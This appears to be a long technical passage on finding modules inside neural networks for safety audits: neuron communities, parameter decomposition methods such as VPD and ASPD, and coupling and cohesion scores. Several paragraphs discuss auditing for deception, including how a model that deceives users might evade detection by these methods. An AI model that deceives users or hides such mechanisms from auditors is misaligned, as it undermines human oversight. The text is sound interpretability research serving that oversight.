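The first factor, $h$, is the neuron's activation. The second, $g$, is a gradient, the rate at which the log probability of that token changes as the activation changes. Their product roughly estimates the effect of switching the neuron off. To check the formula, the researchers applied it to arithmetic prompts. For each type of arithmetic question, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in one layer included between 61% and 93% of the neurons that earlier work had linked to that type.

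Shilov and colleagues then built a co-occurrence graph. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer and counted how often each pair appeared together. Neurons that influence many predictions will often coincide by chance, so they set the strength of each connection to a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds the one expected by chance.

For example, suppose two neurons each appear in 10,000 of a million prompts. They would appear together in about 100 prompts by chance, so 500 shared prompts, an excess of 400, would give a z-score of roughly 40. If each neuron appeared in 200,000 prompts, they would share 40,000 by chance, and the same excess of 400 would give a z-score of only 2 or 3. The researchers kept pairs with a z-score of at least 8.

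They then used the Leiden algorithm to group the neurons at six resolutions. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most influential for over 20% of prompts, much as ACDC sets aside files that have many users. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons and tested them on ten million new prompts.

The researchers test whether a community is necessary and sufficient for a prediction within a chosen set of layers. In each test, they set some neurons' activations to zero and measure the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions.

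| Test | MLP neurons switched off in the chosen layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

A community must pass all three tests on the same layers. The layer necessity test is needed because if the layers contribute nothing to a prediction, keeping any group of neurons in them would appear sufficient. A divergence between the necessity and sufficiency thresholds, such as the 0.37 in the earlier example with "are" and "is", is too small to show necessity and too large to count as preserving the prediction.

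For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed in at least one layer. For the rest, the method did not explain any layer's contribution. Coverage fell to 8.7% when the researchers required passes in at least four layers, and to 3.3% when they required at least twelve. Even a pass is only a partial explanation, because the attention heads and all the other layers continue to work normally during the tests.

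Some communities pass by chance, since the method tries many communities and sets of layers. To estimate how often this happens, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between communities within each layer. In a separate run that built the communities from one million prompts, the shuffled communities covered about 3% of prompts, while the real ones covered 9.9%.

The same run provides the best evidence on what should count as a connection. Selecting neurons by activation alone gave coverage of 2.5% to 2.7%, slightly below that of the shuffled communities. Selecting them by only the second factor in the formula gave 6.3%. Strong activity is therefore a poor guide to which neurons a prediction depends on, at least in this model. ULCMOD measures activity over whole texts, so this result does not refute it, but an auditor should not assume that ULCMOD's modules are units of computation.

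Coverage also depended on the choice of resolution. The best single setting covered 5.7% of prompts, and the six settings together covered 10.3%. Adding eight more raised coverage by only about 0.1 percentage points, so a finer search over resolutions would not cover many of the remaining prompts. Communities from different settings can share neurons, so an auditor can't treat the combined collection as a division of the network into separate modules.

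### Six neurons that handle "an"

One community helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". The researchers then studied six of its neurons, each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14. Those six layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons in total.

Shilov and colleagues tested how reliably the six neurons handle this behaviour on 8,000 prompts ending in the article "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. Switching off the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while switching off six random neurons changed most predictions very little. When the researchers kept the six neurons and four always-on neurons but switched off all the other MLP neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

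Even this unusually clear group of six neurons was not always necessary for a correct prediction. Without it, the model could still predict "example" after "to give you an", presumably because other parts of the model recognise the common phrase.

The researchers also tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed. In every case, they kept the always-on neurons and switched off the rest of the MLP neurons in the six layers. The table identifies each neuron by its layer.

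| Neurons kept from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | About 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect by itself, but the group works almost as well without it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" because the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. An auditor who switched them off one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

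Other communities are less redundant. In a community of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. An auditor therefore has to test combinations of neurons in each community before deciding which neurons to monitor or remove.

### From groups of neurons to modules an auditor could name

A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities, all from one resolution, into eight classes. The last column counts only prompts that at least one of these communities explains.

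| Class | Example | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Completing "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | Making "fraction" less likely | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closing a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | Promoting football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | Finishing a split word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Adding two numbers | 3.7% | 2.9% |
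| Grammar | Choosing a vowel word after "an" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | No clear common function | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. Still, most of these communities clearly handle small tasks involving words, grammar or layout. The communities closest to what an auditor might call a module are in the retrieval and computation class. They include a group of eight neurons that helps with addition and a group of 42 that supports multiplication and division, including unit conversion.

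None of the classes concerns planning or deception, but this is not evidence that such communities are absent. The classifier had no labels for plans, goals or honesty, so it would have had to put any such community under another label. Most of the prompts came from ordinary documents, in which the model had little occasion to deceive anyone. The method also examines only the last position in a prompt, while a plan or a lie may depend on computations at many positions.

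Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, searched directly for broad skills in three models of the Llama 2 generation. The nodes of their graph were whole weight matrices, such as those that compute an MLP's output, instead of neurons. They asked ChatGPT which skills the questions in 174 multiple-choice datasets required. Then they pruned each model separately for every dataset to see which matrices kept most of their weights, and linked matrices that mattered for the same skills.

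The Louvain algorithm found communities of matrices with distinct mixtures of skills. But when the researchers grouped the skills by the matrices they relied on, the groups matched categories from cognitive science, such as memory or social cognition, about as well as random groups would (the adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance). Retraining only the community that matched a skill was not clearly better than retraining a random set of matrices of the same size, and retraining the whole model worked best.

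This seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that tasks in the same domain share more of their most important neurons than tasks in different domains do. The size of the nodes may explain the difference, because one matrix contains the weights of thousands of neurons with different functions, and averaging could hide any specialisation among them. The retraining result is also indirect evidence of where the existing skill resides, because it shows where new learning helps. Bhandari and colleagues still give auditors a reason not to expect a model's modules to follow familiar categories of human thought.

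A module for planning, if one exists, would probably need many of the small functions in the table, plus attention heads to carry information between positions. Grouping MLP neurons does not show how these parts work together. Shilov and colleagues have not yet worked out how the neurons inside most communities interact, or tested whether their copying group works with induction heads. To check a larger module, an auditor would first have to trace these connections.

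A more practical approach is to start with the behaviour the auditor cares about. Shilov and colleagues added nearly 500,000 prompts on subjects such as foreign-language grammar, code and quiz questions to help the method find particular functions. An auditor could add prompts on which the model deceives a user, along with closely matched prompts on which it answers honestly. A community that passes the tests only on the deceptive prompts would be worth investigating and perhaps monitoring. Finding no such community would not show that the model lacks a mechanism for deception, because the method may have missed it or it may involve too many neurons to form a small group.

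## Splitting a network's weights into components

Methods that group neurons are based on the assumption that the neuron is the right basic unit. If a computation uses only part of each of many neurons, no grouping of whole neurons will isolate it. Parameter decomposition instead splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices. The goal is for each simple matrix to perform one small computation.

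### Why neurons and heads may be the wrong parts

Superposition can give a neuron several functions, and a function can also be spread over several attention heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a four-layer language model in which one head directed about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Other heads in the same layer also attended to recent tokens, which an auditor might have missed by labelling this one head the previous-token module. The researchers traced the behaviour to two pieces of the weights that span these heads. Removing one of the pieces sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

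These pieces are rank-one matrices, the simplest kind. A rank-one matrix computes one number, which measures how far its input points in a fixed "read" direction. It then outputs that multiple of a fixed "write" direction. Any matrix is a sum of such pieces, but the sum is not unique. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

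One way to split the weights handles the two inputs separately, while the other handles their sum and their difference. Both reproduce the weights exactly, so the weights alone don't determine which pieces the network uses. A decomposition method has to add requirements, and its results depend on them.

Bushnaq and colleagues, from Goodfire and the research programme MATS, call their method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It has two predecessors from 2025. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) needed a lot of compute because each of its components was as large as the whole model. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) introduced the rank-one components, which need less compute, and tested them by removing random amounts of each. Researchers used both methods mainly on toy models. When the VPD team trained a decomposition with random removals alone, a deliberate search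 could still find removals that made the model perform worse than random guessing.

### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix $W$ as

$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{C}U_cV_c^{\top}+\Delta,$$

where $V_c$ is a read direction and $U_c$ a write direction. Each product $U_cV_c^{\top}$ is a subcomponent. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce. Training pushes it towards zero, and VPD treats it as unnecessary on every input.

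A separate neural network predicts which subcomponents matter. It takes in the model's internal activations and gives each subcomponent an importance score $g$ between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. A score of 1 means that removing the subcomponent should change the model's output, and a score of 0 means that it should not. To test the scores, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1.$$

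A subcomponent with a score of 1 therefore stays at full strength, while one with a score of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. VPD measures the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's. It samples some values of $r$ at random and finds others by adversarial search, which adjusts them step by step to maximize the divergence. Training then changes the subcomponents and the predictor to reduce the divergence, even for the adversarial values.

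The method aims for four properties:

- Parameter faithfulness: the subcomponents and the remainder add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: as few subcomponents as possible matter on any one input.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: any selection that includes all the important subcomponents gives nearly the original output.
- Simplicity: each subcomponent contains as little machinery as possible.

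Even a rank-one matrix can combine unrelated functions. In some decompositions, a subcomponent seemed to perform one function when the input pointed along its read direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. VPD discourages this with a penalty that grows roughly as $n\log_2(1+n)$ for a subcomponent that matters $n$ times. The penalty is about 25 for one subcomponent that matters eight times, but about 19 in total for two that matter four times each, so training favours using two separate subcomponents.

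The importance predictor makes VPD harder to use in an audit. The predictor's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Nobody has interpreted the predictor, so an auditor can trust its scores only as far as the ablation tests support them.

### Why unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination

Suppose one subcomponent raises a token's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. VPD therefore has to count both as important. A method that only removed all the supposedly unneeded parts together could classify both as unimportant.

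Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. Each text in the training data has its own component, which by itself makes the model produce the original output on that text and is marked as important only there. One last component makes the sum equal the original weights. This decomposition reproduces every training output with a single component at a time, but it reveals nothing about how the model works and fails on new text.

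The lookup table passes a test that removes all the "unimportant" components at once. It fails if only some are removed, because the remaining ones, made for other texts, interfere with the output. Requiring the network to work whichever combination of unimportant components is removed rules out the lookup table.

The same requirement lets explanations of individual inputs add up. Let $S_1$ contain the subcomponents that matter on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ those that matter on $x_2$. Any subcomponent found only in $S_2$ is unimportant on $x_1$, so keeping it should do no harm there. If $f(x\,|\,S)$ is the output on $x$ with only the subcomponents in $S$, then

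$$f(x_1\,|\,S_1)\approx f(x_1\,|\,S_1\cup S_2)\quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2\,|\,S_2)\approx f(x_2\,|\,S_1\cup S_2).$$

The combined set therefore works for both inputs. Researchers could in principle extend it input by input to a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets, and eventually to the whole model. This is close to what a component-wise audit needs, but it depends on the approximation holding for untested combinations and inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough.

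### A language model in 10,000 pieces

In one experiment, VPD decomposed 24 weight matrices in a 67-million-parameter language model trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. It did not decompose the matrices that convert tokens into activations and activations back into tokens. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position.

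The table shows how well parts of the decomposition predict text. The loss is the average negative log probability of the correct next token, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What remains in the model | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
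| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents after random partial removal of unneeded ones | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with scores above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with scores above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with scores above zero gives a model about as good as the original was 12% of the way through training, even though the remainder contributes little to ordinary predictions. Those subcomponents may be enough to explain the main features of a prediction, but an auditor interested in rare behaviour would also want to know what the remainder contributes.

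Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. One activates on the word "it", and another mostly matters on forms of "to be" that follow "it" or "there". Together they help the model detect phrases such as "it is". To compare interpretability across methods, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent mattered and one on which it did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When they ignored importance scores below 0.1, VPD did about as well as transcoders, which are wider, simpler networks that imitate a model's MLPs.

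Transcoders tend to split one feature into many narrow ones when they have more capacity. But VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether the researchers gave it half or four times the usual number. This stability is useful for an audit because it means the number of parts is not just a setting the user chooses, as it is with WCA or ULCMOD.

The individual subcomponents are less stable. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The researchers suspect there may be many equally faithful decompositions rather than one correct set of mechanisms. An auditor should at least check whether a safety-relevant finding survives a second run.

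VPD also has difficulty with parts that a model always uses. The two subcomponents behind the previous-token behaviour matter on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens. According to a comment under *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the post that announced the work, the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

### Six subcomponents or 150

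After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicted "her" when they removed everything else. They then repeated the search, requiring the prediction to withstand random and adversarial removals.

| Subcomponents in the set | Probability of "her" with all others removed | Probability of "her" under adversarial removal |
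|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry information associated with women from "princess" to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. The six still produce "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But they do not suppress other pathways that favour different words, which is why adversarial removal can destroy the prediction. They also give "her" a higher probability than the original model's 0.586, which suggests that they omit computation that normally lowers it.

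A bracket-closing example shows how this can mislead an auditor. When the text is "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention outputs in the second layer lowers it to 0.015, so those outputs matter. But if the researchers first remove everything outside the 158 subcomponents they found for this behaviour, removing the same outputs leaves the probability at about 1. If that first removal is adversarial, the probability falls to 0.021. Only the adversarial version reproduces the layer's importance in the intact model.

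Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers identify subnetworks without adversarial tests. It could affect the neuron communities found by Shilov and colleagues, because their sufficiency test switches off all the other neurons at once.

Even the larger sets do not specify what their subcomponents do. The researchers draw arrows between subcomponents based on how strongly one influences another on a particular prompt. The resulting graph can show where information goes, but nobody can calculate the model's output from it. An auditor could not use it to derive guarantees about what one subcomponent passes to the next over a range of inputs.

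### Changing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent has a distinct job, changing it should have a predictable effect. The researchers found one that becomes active after a character that starts an emoticon, such as a colon. They replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked but had some unwanted effects on other text.

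Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on ten examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but larger ones in the rest of the data. With 947 examples, its side effects were smaller in both places. The researchers chose this task because the model had several subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so other behaviours may be harder to edit.

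*Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, a hackathon project using the same decomposition, offers a little more evidence. Fine-tuning the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German gave better results than fine-tuning a wider selection. Both experiments suggest that some subcomponents are useful for changing a behaviour, but neither shows that the chosen subcomponents contain all of it.

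### How much adversarial search the decomposition withstands

The most important result for auditing comes from removing only subcomponents that the predictor marks as irrelevant. The researchers ran the adversarial search for different numbers of steps and measured how much the predictions changed.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
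| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Even 0.83 is above the 0.7 that Shilov and colleagues took as evidence that a group of neurons was necessary. A model that guessed evenly among all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 320 steps, the altered model is therefore far worse than even guessing, because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. A longer or better search might raise the divergence above 40.2.

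Bushnaq and colleagues agree that the decomposition is not robust enough, but argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a model with superposition, circuits that are idle on an input still add a little noise to the output. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each change a token's score by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards, so that the changes cancel. If an adversary removes all the circuits that push downwards, the remaining 500 raise the score by 5, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the model was using all 1,000 circuits to make its prediction.

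They suggest instead, as a practical standard, that a decomposition should withstand the removals people might realistically make, on the inputs they care about. This is reasonable for editing. A developer who wants to erase some knowledge of biology can remove the relevant subcomponents and test the resulting model on unrelated text. It doesn't matter much if some other, carefully chosen set of removals would ruin the model.

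To leave the supposedly irrelevant subcomponents out of a safety argument, an auditor has to show that they cannot change the relevant output. Nobody removes subcomponents from a deployed model, so the figure of 40.2 does not mean that an attacker could cause the same failure with a prompt. But an unusual prompt changes how strongly each subcomponent acts, and effects that cancel on ordinary text might stop cancelling. The importance scores put no worst-case limit on this, so they cannot establish freedom from interference.

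Noise may not explain the whole result either. The researchers made the search use the same values of $r$ across a batch of 128 texts to stop it from exploiting accidents in a single text. Values that ruin the output on so many texts at once may reveal a systematic fault in the decomposition. But the search could adjust tens of thousands of values, so it may still have exploited accidents of that batch. Applying the same values to new texts would help distinguish the two explanations.

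### From subcomponents to larger components

Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, while a module would normally span several. VPD therefore includes an optional clustering step based on minimum description length, the principle that the best grouping allows the shortest description of the data. If there are $k$ groups, the cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\left(\log_2 k+\alpha\, r_i\right),$$

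where $s_i$ is the number of positions at which group $i$ matters and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. A group matters whenever any of its members does. The first term is the cost of naming the group, and the second is the cost of describing its contents. The user sets $\alpha$, which determines how much the contents count.

Merging two subcomponents saves a name when both matter, but adds unnecessary contents when only one does. For two that matter equally often, merging lowers the cost if

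$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

where $q$ is the probability that one matters when the other does. With 10,000 groups and $\alpha=10$, they should merge if $q$ is above about 0.6. With $\alpha=1$, 0.13 is enough. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent on its own and repeatedly merges pairs, choosing at random among the cheapest merges to avoid getting stuck. It keeps the grouping from the point at which further merging no longer shortens the description.

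Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used these groups because they could usually interpret the subcomponents without them. They also did not tune $\alpha$ carefully. But one group was informative in the bracket example, where it joined subcomponents in two attention layers that respond to opening angle brackets.

The decomposition is still far from a set of modules an auditor could use. Even a very small language model yields about 10,000 parts, too many to write contracts for by hand. The clustering joins subcomponents that matter at the same position, but parts of one mechanism often work at different positions. For example, the subcomponents of an induction head that search for an earlier token and those that mark it may never matter at the same position. The clustering objective also leaves out how strongly the groups affect one another, so a short description does not guarantee few connections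 between them.

### ASPD and larger models

In a May 2026 post narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), the VPD team described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A later comparison, *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), gives reason for caution. It tested VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models and introduced an alternative, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD).

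VPD trains subcomponents based on how removing them changes the model's final output, which is a weak training signal for a matrix many layers earlier. ASPD instead trains subcomponents to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to. It also learns a set of features that reconstruct the activations in the residual stream, and pairs each feature with one subcomponent, which is on exactly when the feature is active. On average, 32 subcomponents are on at each position.

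The table gives a language model's accuracy at finding the odd one out, where guessing would score 20%. It also gives the results of editing, in which Cao and colleagues removed subcomponents linked to a chosen feature and measured what share of the total change in features occurred in that feature.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy, ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
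| Odd-one-out accuracy, VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Change on the chosen feature, ASPD | 4.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Change on the chosen feature, VPD | 1.7% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

ASPD's subcomponents are much easier to interpret. On Qwen-3-8B, its edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random subcomponents, but about 95% of the change was still in other features. VPD might have done better with more tuning, since its developers warn that several settings usually need adjusting for each new model. Ignoring low importance scores raised VPD's accuracy on GPT-2 to 53%, but left it at 26% or less on the two larger models.

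Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 subcomponents in total. They studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The method recovered parts of a mechanism other researchers had already mapped, in which some attention heads detect the repeated name and others steer the model away from predicting it. Removing one pair of subcomponents from the weights largely suppressed one step of this mechanism. Some parts were less specific than expected, such as one for a token after any name rather than only after "John".

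ASPD gains interpretability at larger sizes partly by dropping two of VPD's requirements. Its subcomponents don't have to add up to the original weights, and its training doesn't ensure that unneeded ones can be removed in any combination. When Cao and colleagues added a random version of the removal test to a related method based on transcoders, odd-one-out accuracy on Qwen-3-8B fell from 60% to 22%. They still think the removal requirement provides important properties, but are unsure whether components that satisfy it can be obtained. Without it, an auditor has no reason to expect explanations of separate inputs to combine.

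Another way to reduce the computation is to keep the adversarial test but decompose less of the model's behaviour. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) train the decomposition on a mixture of target data and other data, and penalise the use of subcomponents twice as heavily on the other data. An auditor could use examples of deception as the target data. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, a decomposition based on a subset of the data will not reveal all of a model's subcomponents, so the auditor would still have to limit what the rest of the model could do.

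## Measuring coupling and cohesion

Once an auditor has a proposed decomposition, the next step is to measure how separate its modules are. Researchers usually do this with scores for coupling and cohesion. These scores take little compute and help in comparing decompositions, but each one reduces many connections to a single number, so a good score doesn't rule out a single connection that would make a safety argument fail.

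### Three scores on one graph

Suppose a system has six parts in two groups of three. Each part connects to the other two in its group, so each group has three internal connections. One more connection links the two groups.

TurboMQ, the score that Bunch tries to maximise, starts from a cluster factor for each module. If module $i$ has $\mu_i$ internal connections and $\varepsilon_i$ connections to other modules, its cluster factor is

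$$CF_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\frac{1}{2}\varepsilon_i}.$$

The formula halves the number of connections between modules because each connection counts against both modules it joins. Each group in the example has a cluster factor of $3/(3+0.5)=0.857$. TurboMQ is the sum of the factors, 1.714, and the normalised version is their average, 0.857.

Newman's $Q$ comes from network science. It compares the share of connections that fall inside modules with the share to expect if the same parts connected at random:

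$$Q=\sum_i\left(e_i-a_i^2\right).$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of all connections that lie inside module $i$, and $a_i$ is the module's share of all connection ends. In the example, six of the seven connections are internal and each group has half of the ends, so $Q=6/7-(1/4+1/4)=0.357$. Zanetti and Schweitzer (2012), in *A Network Perspective on Software Modularity*, divide $Q$ by $1-\sum_i a_i^2$ so that a perfect score is 1, which turns 0.357 into 0.714. Published values are comparable only if they use the same version.

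The normalised cut, or n-cut, adds up the share of each module's connection ends that belong to outside connections:

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_i\frac{\varepsilon_i}{2\mu_i+\varepsilon_i}.$$

The example gives $1/7+1/7=0.286$. Lower values are better, unlike with the other two scores.

| Division | Average cluster factor | Newman's $Q$ | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of three | 0.857 | 0.357 | 0.286 |
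| Same graph, one linking part moved to the other group | 0.650 | 0.122 | 0.700 |
| Same graph, all six parts in one module | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two groups with 100 internal connections each and one between them | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.010 |

All three scores get worse when a part moves to the wrong group. Only $Q$ penalises putting everything in one module.

The scores can also disagree about which division is best. The next table applies them to the seven-file infusion pump.

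| Division of the pump | TurboMQ | Newman's $Q$ | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC's two modules | 1.69 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Three modules with higher TurboMQ | 1.74 | 0.19 | 1.26 |
| The developers' three modules | 1.47 | 0.21 | 1.53 |

TurboMQ favours the division that separates the driver from the dose module, while $Q$ and n-cut favour ACDC's. None of them favours the developers' division, because log.c forms a module by itself there. It has no internal connections and serves both of the other modules, so its cluster factor is zero. The developers may still have good reasons to keep the log apart. (An n-cut also tends to grow with the number of modules, so it is best used to compare divisions with the same number.)

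### Why an average cannot show freedom from interference

The cluster factor does not measure how much harm a connection between groups could do. In the case with 100 internal connections per group, it is a high 0.995 whether the single connection between the groups only carries messages to a log or could let a fault in one module disable the emergency stop in the other.

Freedom from interference must hold for every route between modules, so one harmful connection disproves it, even if all the others are harmless. A cluster factor of 1 does not rule out connections that the extractor missed.

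A dangerous connection can improve the score. In the pump, the limiter sometimes overwrites the constant $k$ that the driver uses. If an extractor added this connection to the graph, the TurboMQ of ACDC's division would rise from 1.69 to 1.71, because ACDC put both files in the same module and TurboMQ counts connections within a module as cohesion.

Weighting connections by their average strength does not solve the problem, because rare effects barely change an average, as with the residue. If the link between the two large groups had an effect of 50 on one input in 100,000 and no effect on the rest, and every internal link had an average effect of 1, the cluster factor would round to 1.000.

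### Overlap between the parts that tasks use

Researchers who divide neural networks often define coupling and cohesion differently, as overlaps between the sets of weights or neurons that the network uses for different inputs. They usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of items in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

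*Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines cohesion and coupling for image classifiers in terms of their filters. The cohesion of a class is the average overlap between the filters used for pairs of images from that class. The coupling of two classes is the overlap between their modules. For example, if one cat picture uses filters 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another uses 1, 2, 3 and 5, they share three of five filters, and the cohesion is 0.6. If the cat module contains filters 1 to 5 and the dog module contains filters 4 to 8, they share two of eight, and the coupling is 0.25.

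These definitions take little account of connections. The two groups of three parts in the first example share no parts, so their overlap would be zero whether one connection or nine ran between them. High cohesion also means little by itself, because a network that used every filter for every image would score 1 on both cohesion and coupling. Qi and colleagues found that, in ordinary training, a network used most of its filters for every image and both scores stayed high.

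### One module per class

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, divided each of 16 small classifiers into modules, one per class. The networks had one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons and sorted images of digits, letters, clothes or Japanese characters into ten classes. To build the module for a class, they kept the weights that were active on examples of that class. A module with only those weights would assign any image to its class, so they put back some of the weights that help recognise other classes. To classify an image, they ran all ten modules and took the most confident answer.

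Their final method lost only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on average, but its modules overlapped heavily, with an average Jaccard index between 0.40 and 0.75 depending on the network. Another variant had the lowest overlap, but its accuracy averaged 22.93%. In 14 of the 16 networks, its overlap was 0.14 or less and its accuracy averaged 13%, barely above guessing. In the other two, its accuracy was 96% and 84%, but its modules overlapped by 0.45 and 0.54. An auditor who chose the decomposition with the lowest coupling would have chosen one that could no longer perform the network's task.

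Pan and Rajan also combined modules from different networks. A module for the digit 1 and a module for the letter I, run together, told the two apart with 57.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A network trained on those two classes reached 96.3%. The digit module had learned to distinguish a 1 from other digits, but not from an I. In contract terms, pairing it with a letter module violated an unstated assumption, which no overlap score would have revealed.

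Qi and colleagues instead build the separation in during training. Their method, Modularizing-while-Training (MwT), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{class}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{cohesion}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{coupling},$$

where the first term is the usual classification loss and the user sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The second term falls as images of one class use more similar filters, and the third falls as images of different classes use less similar ones. Small extra networks, trained alongside the classifier, predict which filters each image needs. The table compares MwT with CNNSplitter, which divides a network after ordinary training. The figures are averages over four classifiers.

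| | Original network | CNNSplitter | MwT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.66% | 89.77% | 91.53% |
| Filters kept in each module | – | 56.76% | 14.58% |
| Cohesion | – | 0.906 | 0.940 |
| Coupling | – | 0.578 | 0.222 |

MwT's modules are much smaller and overlap less, with a modest loss of accuracy. But the coupling and cohesion scores depend on a threshold that the user applies after training. By default, a module leaves out any filter that the network uses for 90% or fewer of the images in the class. When Qi and colleagues raised this threshold from 10% to 90% in one network, coupling fell from 0.36 to 0.24 and cohesion rose from 0.86 to 0.94, although the network had not changed. The higher threshold discards filters that matter only for unusual images, and an auditor may care most about those. In two larger designs, an average of 17% of the filters were in none of the ten modules.

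*Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) distinguishes modularising before, during and after training. Someone who inherits a finished model can use only the after-training methods, unless the developer agrees to retrain it. For developers who can retrain, *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) introduced MODA, which shapes each layer's activations directly and so needs no extra networks to select weights. Its modules had up to 24 times fewer weights and 37 times less weight overlap than those of earlier methods, without losing accuracy.

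Dividing a model by class has limits that better training can't remove. Each module runs from the input to the final answer, so it is a smaller classifier rather than a step in a larger computation. Because the modules pass nothing to each other, an auditor can't chain their guarantees as with the pump's limiter and driver. Many hazards also involve two classes at once, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow. In a language model, the classes are tens of thousands of tokens, and none of them stands for deception.

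### A test that combines overlap with behaviour

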